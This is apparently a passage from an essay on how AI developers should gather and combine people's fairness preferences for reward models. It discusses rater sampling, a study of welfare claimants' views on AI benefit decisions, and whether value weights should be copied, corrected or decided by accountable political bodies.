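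If the answers mention only money, a rater who favors the poor may be a utilitarian who thinks the poor would benefit more from it. A system that learned from such ratings would have no basis for deciding how to allocate health care or its own time. Raters should therefore also see cases that describe the benefit to each person. Because words such as "disadvantaged" and "income" changed choices in several experiments, developers should also vary the wording across raters and test the reward model on wordings that were not in its training data.

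The choice of country matters at least as much. In the global study, most Canadians were meritocrats and most people in China were libertarians, so ratings from the two countries would produce different reward models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training on the pooled answers of unrepresentative contractors combines their preferences by some rule, but does not produce society's preferences. Sampling the world in proportion to population would avoid favoring the countries where contractors live, but it would also let people in the most populous countries settle questions that arise elsewhere, which many would reject.

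### Guessing what welfare claimants want

A developer might hope that careful raters can represent people missing from the sample. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested whether people who don't claim benefits know what claimants want. They asked 987 Americans, a fifth of them claimants, whether a public servant or an AI program should decide on benefit claims. The program decided claims one to six weeks faster than the usual eight, but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more of them. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program), either for themselves or as they thought the other group would.

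On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants' answers were 5.9 points less favorable to the program than non-claimants'. When non-claimants tried to answer as claimants would, they overestimated claimants' support by 6.4 points, so their guesses were no closer to claimants' answers than their own answers were. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' support by 4.8 points.

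A second study, with 1,462 people in Britain, included about as many claimants as non-claimants and paid participants for accurate guesses. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' support by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Having claimed other benefits in the past, or knowing a claimant, made no detectable difference to non-claimants' guesses. In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave accuracy about the same weight, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

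The gaps are small compared with the differences within each group. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the British answers had a standard deviation of about 29 points, so whether someone claims benefits is a weak predictor of their opinion. But even a consistent difference almost disappears when the answers are pooled. If a fifth of raters are claimants and their answers are 5.9 points lower, the overall average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'.

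Relying on spectators, as advised, carries a risk because they may be wrong about what a decision does to the people it affects. A developer can ask spectators how to weigh gains and losses, and ask claimants how large those gains and losses are.

### Copying, correcting or leaving the choice to politics

One argument for copying popular views is that developers have no special authority over questions of justice. If most people think hard work deserves more pay, a company that trains its system to ignore effort imposes a minority's view on everyone who uses it. People may also reject decisions they find unfair.

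There may be no single popular view to copy. In the example, X wins, Y wins or the two tie, depending on the voting rule and on whether someone adds a near-copy of an option to the list. Even a developer who claims only to follow the public has chosen the rule, the raters and the options.

The argument for correcting raters' answers is easiest to accept when the raters have made a mistake. Some who prefer (10, 10, 10) to (12, 14, 25) may not have noticed that everyone is better off in the second. A developer can point this out and ask again, much as Robson and colleagues did with answers about health. If people stand by their answers, the developer has less reason to call them confused. Discarding those answers on the grounds that levelling down is wrong would take a side in a philosophical dispute.

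A developer may sometimes have good reason to correct raters' preferences instead of copying them. If most raters thought that some ethnic group's well-being counted for less, a system that copied them would discriminate against that group. Leaving those preferences uncorrected would also be the developer's choice, and public support would be a poor excuse to the people harmed. But this argument supports firm limits on what the system may do to anyone more than it supports a developer's preferred value of γ.

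The third possibility is to keep the choice out of the training data and let an accountable body make it openly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) provides a technical argument for this. It shows that when the right weights are uncertain or vary between uses, a system trained on one set of weights does worse than an ideal one that keeps a range of options open and applies the weights afterwards. Training directly on the goal works well when the goal is fixed and clear. In distribution, the right weights are usually uncertain or variable, because governments and their priorities change.

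Citizens can find out what a legislature decided, object to it and replace its members, but few people outside a company can now contest how it pools its ratings. A legislature cannot rule on every request that a chatbot receives, though, and its voting rule has flaws of its own. Benefit claimants can also lose out under an elected majority as easily as under a pooled reward. An and Du list as an open problem who should choose the rules for combining preferences and how to make those choices "transparent and contestable".

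The case for a political decision is therefore strongest when a system allocates things that people have a claim to, such as benefits or medical treatment. For everyday advice, the system can often ask the user. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a simple model to show that an assistant that guesses unstated preferences serves people with common tastes best. In the model, asking more questions narrows the gap between these users and others but takes more of users' time. But a person who wants help dividing an inheritance is usually one of the heirs, and asking only that person what is fair gives the other heirs no say.
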